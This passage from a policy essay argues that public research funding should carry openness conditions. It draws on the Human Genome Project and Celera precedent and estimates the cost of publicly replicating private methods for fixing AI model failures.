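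**Public funding tied to openness** has a good precedent in the Human Genome Project, whose leaders agreed in Bermuda in 1996 that their laboratories would release new DNA sequences within about a day. A private company, Celera, also sequenced the genome but restricted access to its data by contract. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes under Celera's restrictions led to 20% to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes in the public domain. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project sequenced it, at most about two years later, but the gap persisted. This suggests that even a short period of contractual control can have lasting effects, though training methods differ from genes.

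A grant condition would settle the rented-agent outcome for publicly funded laboratories by requiring them to choose a supplier whose terms let them publish. It would not apply to research that companies fund themselves. Public funders could still make those companies' secrets less valuable by paying for the same searches and publishing all the results. Ten small runs on each of the ten failures in Anthropic's study would cost at most $96,000 in agent time and perhaps $22,500 in chips for training, plus the cost of testing the results. These runs would probably find many of the methods that companies were keeping secret for those failures, or good substitutes. A public laboratory could not do this for faults that appear only in the largest private models, because it does not have their weights. Access to methods for fixing those faults would still depend on what the companies chose to share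 or were legally required to disclose.
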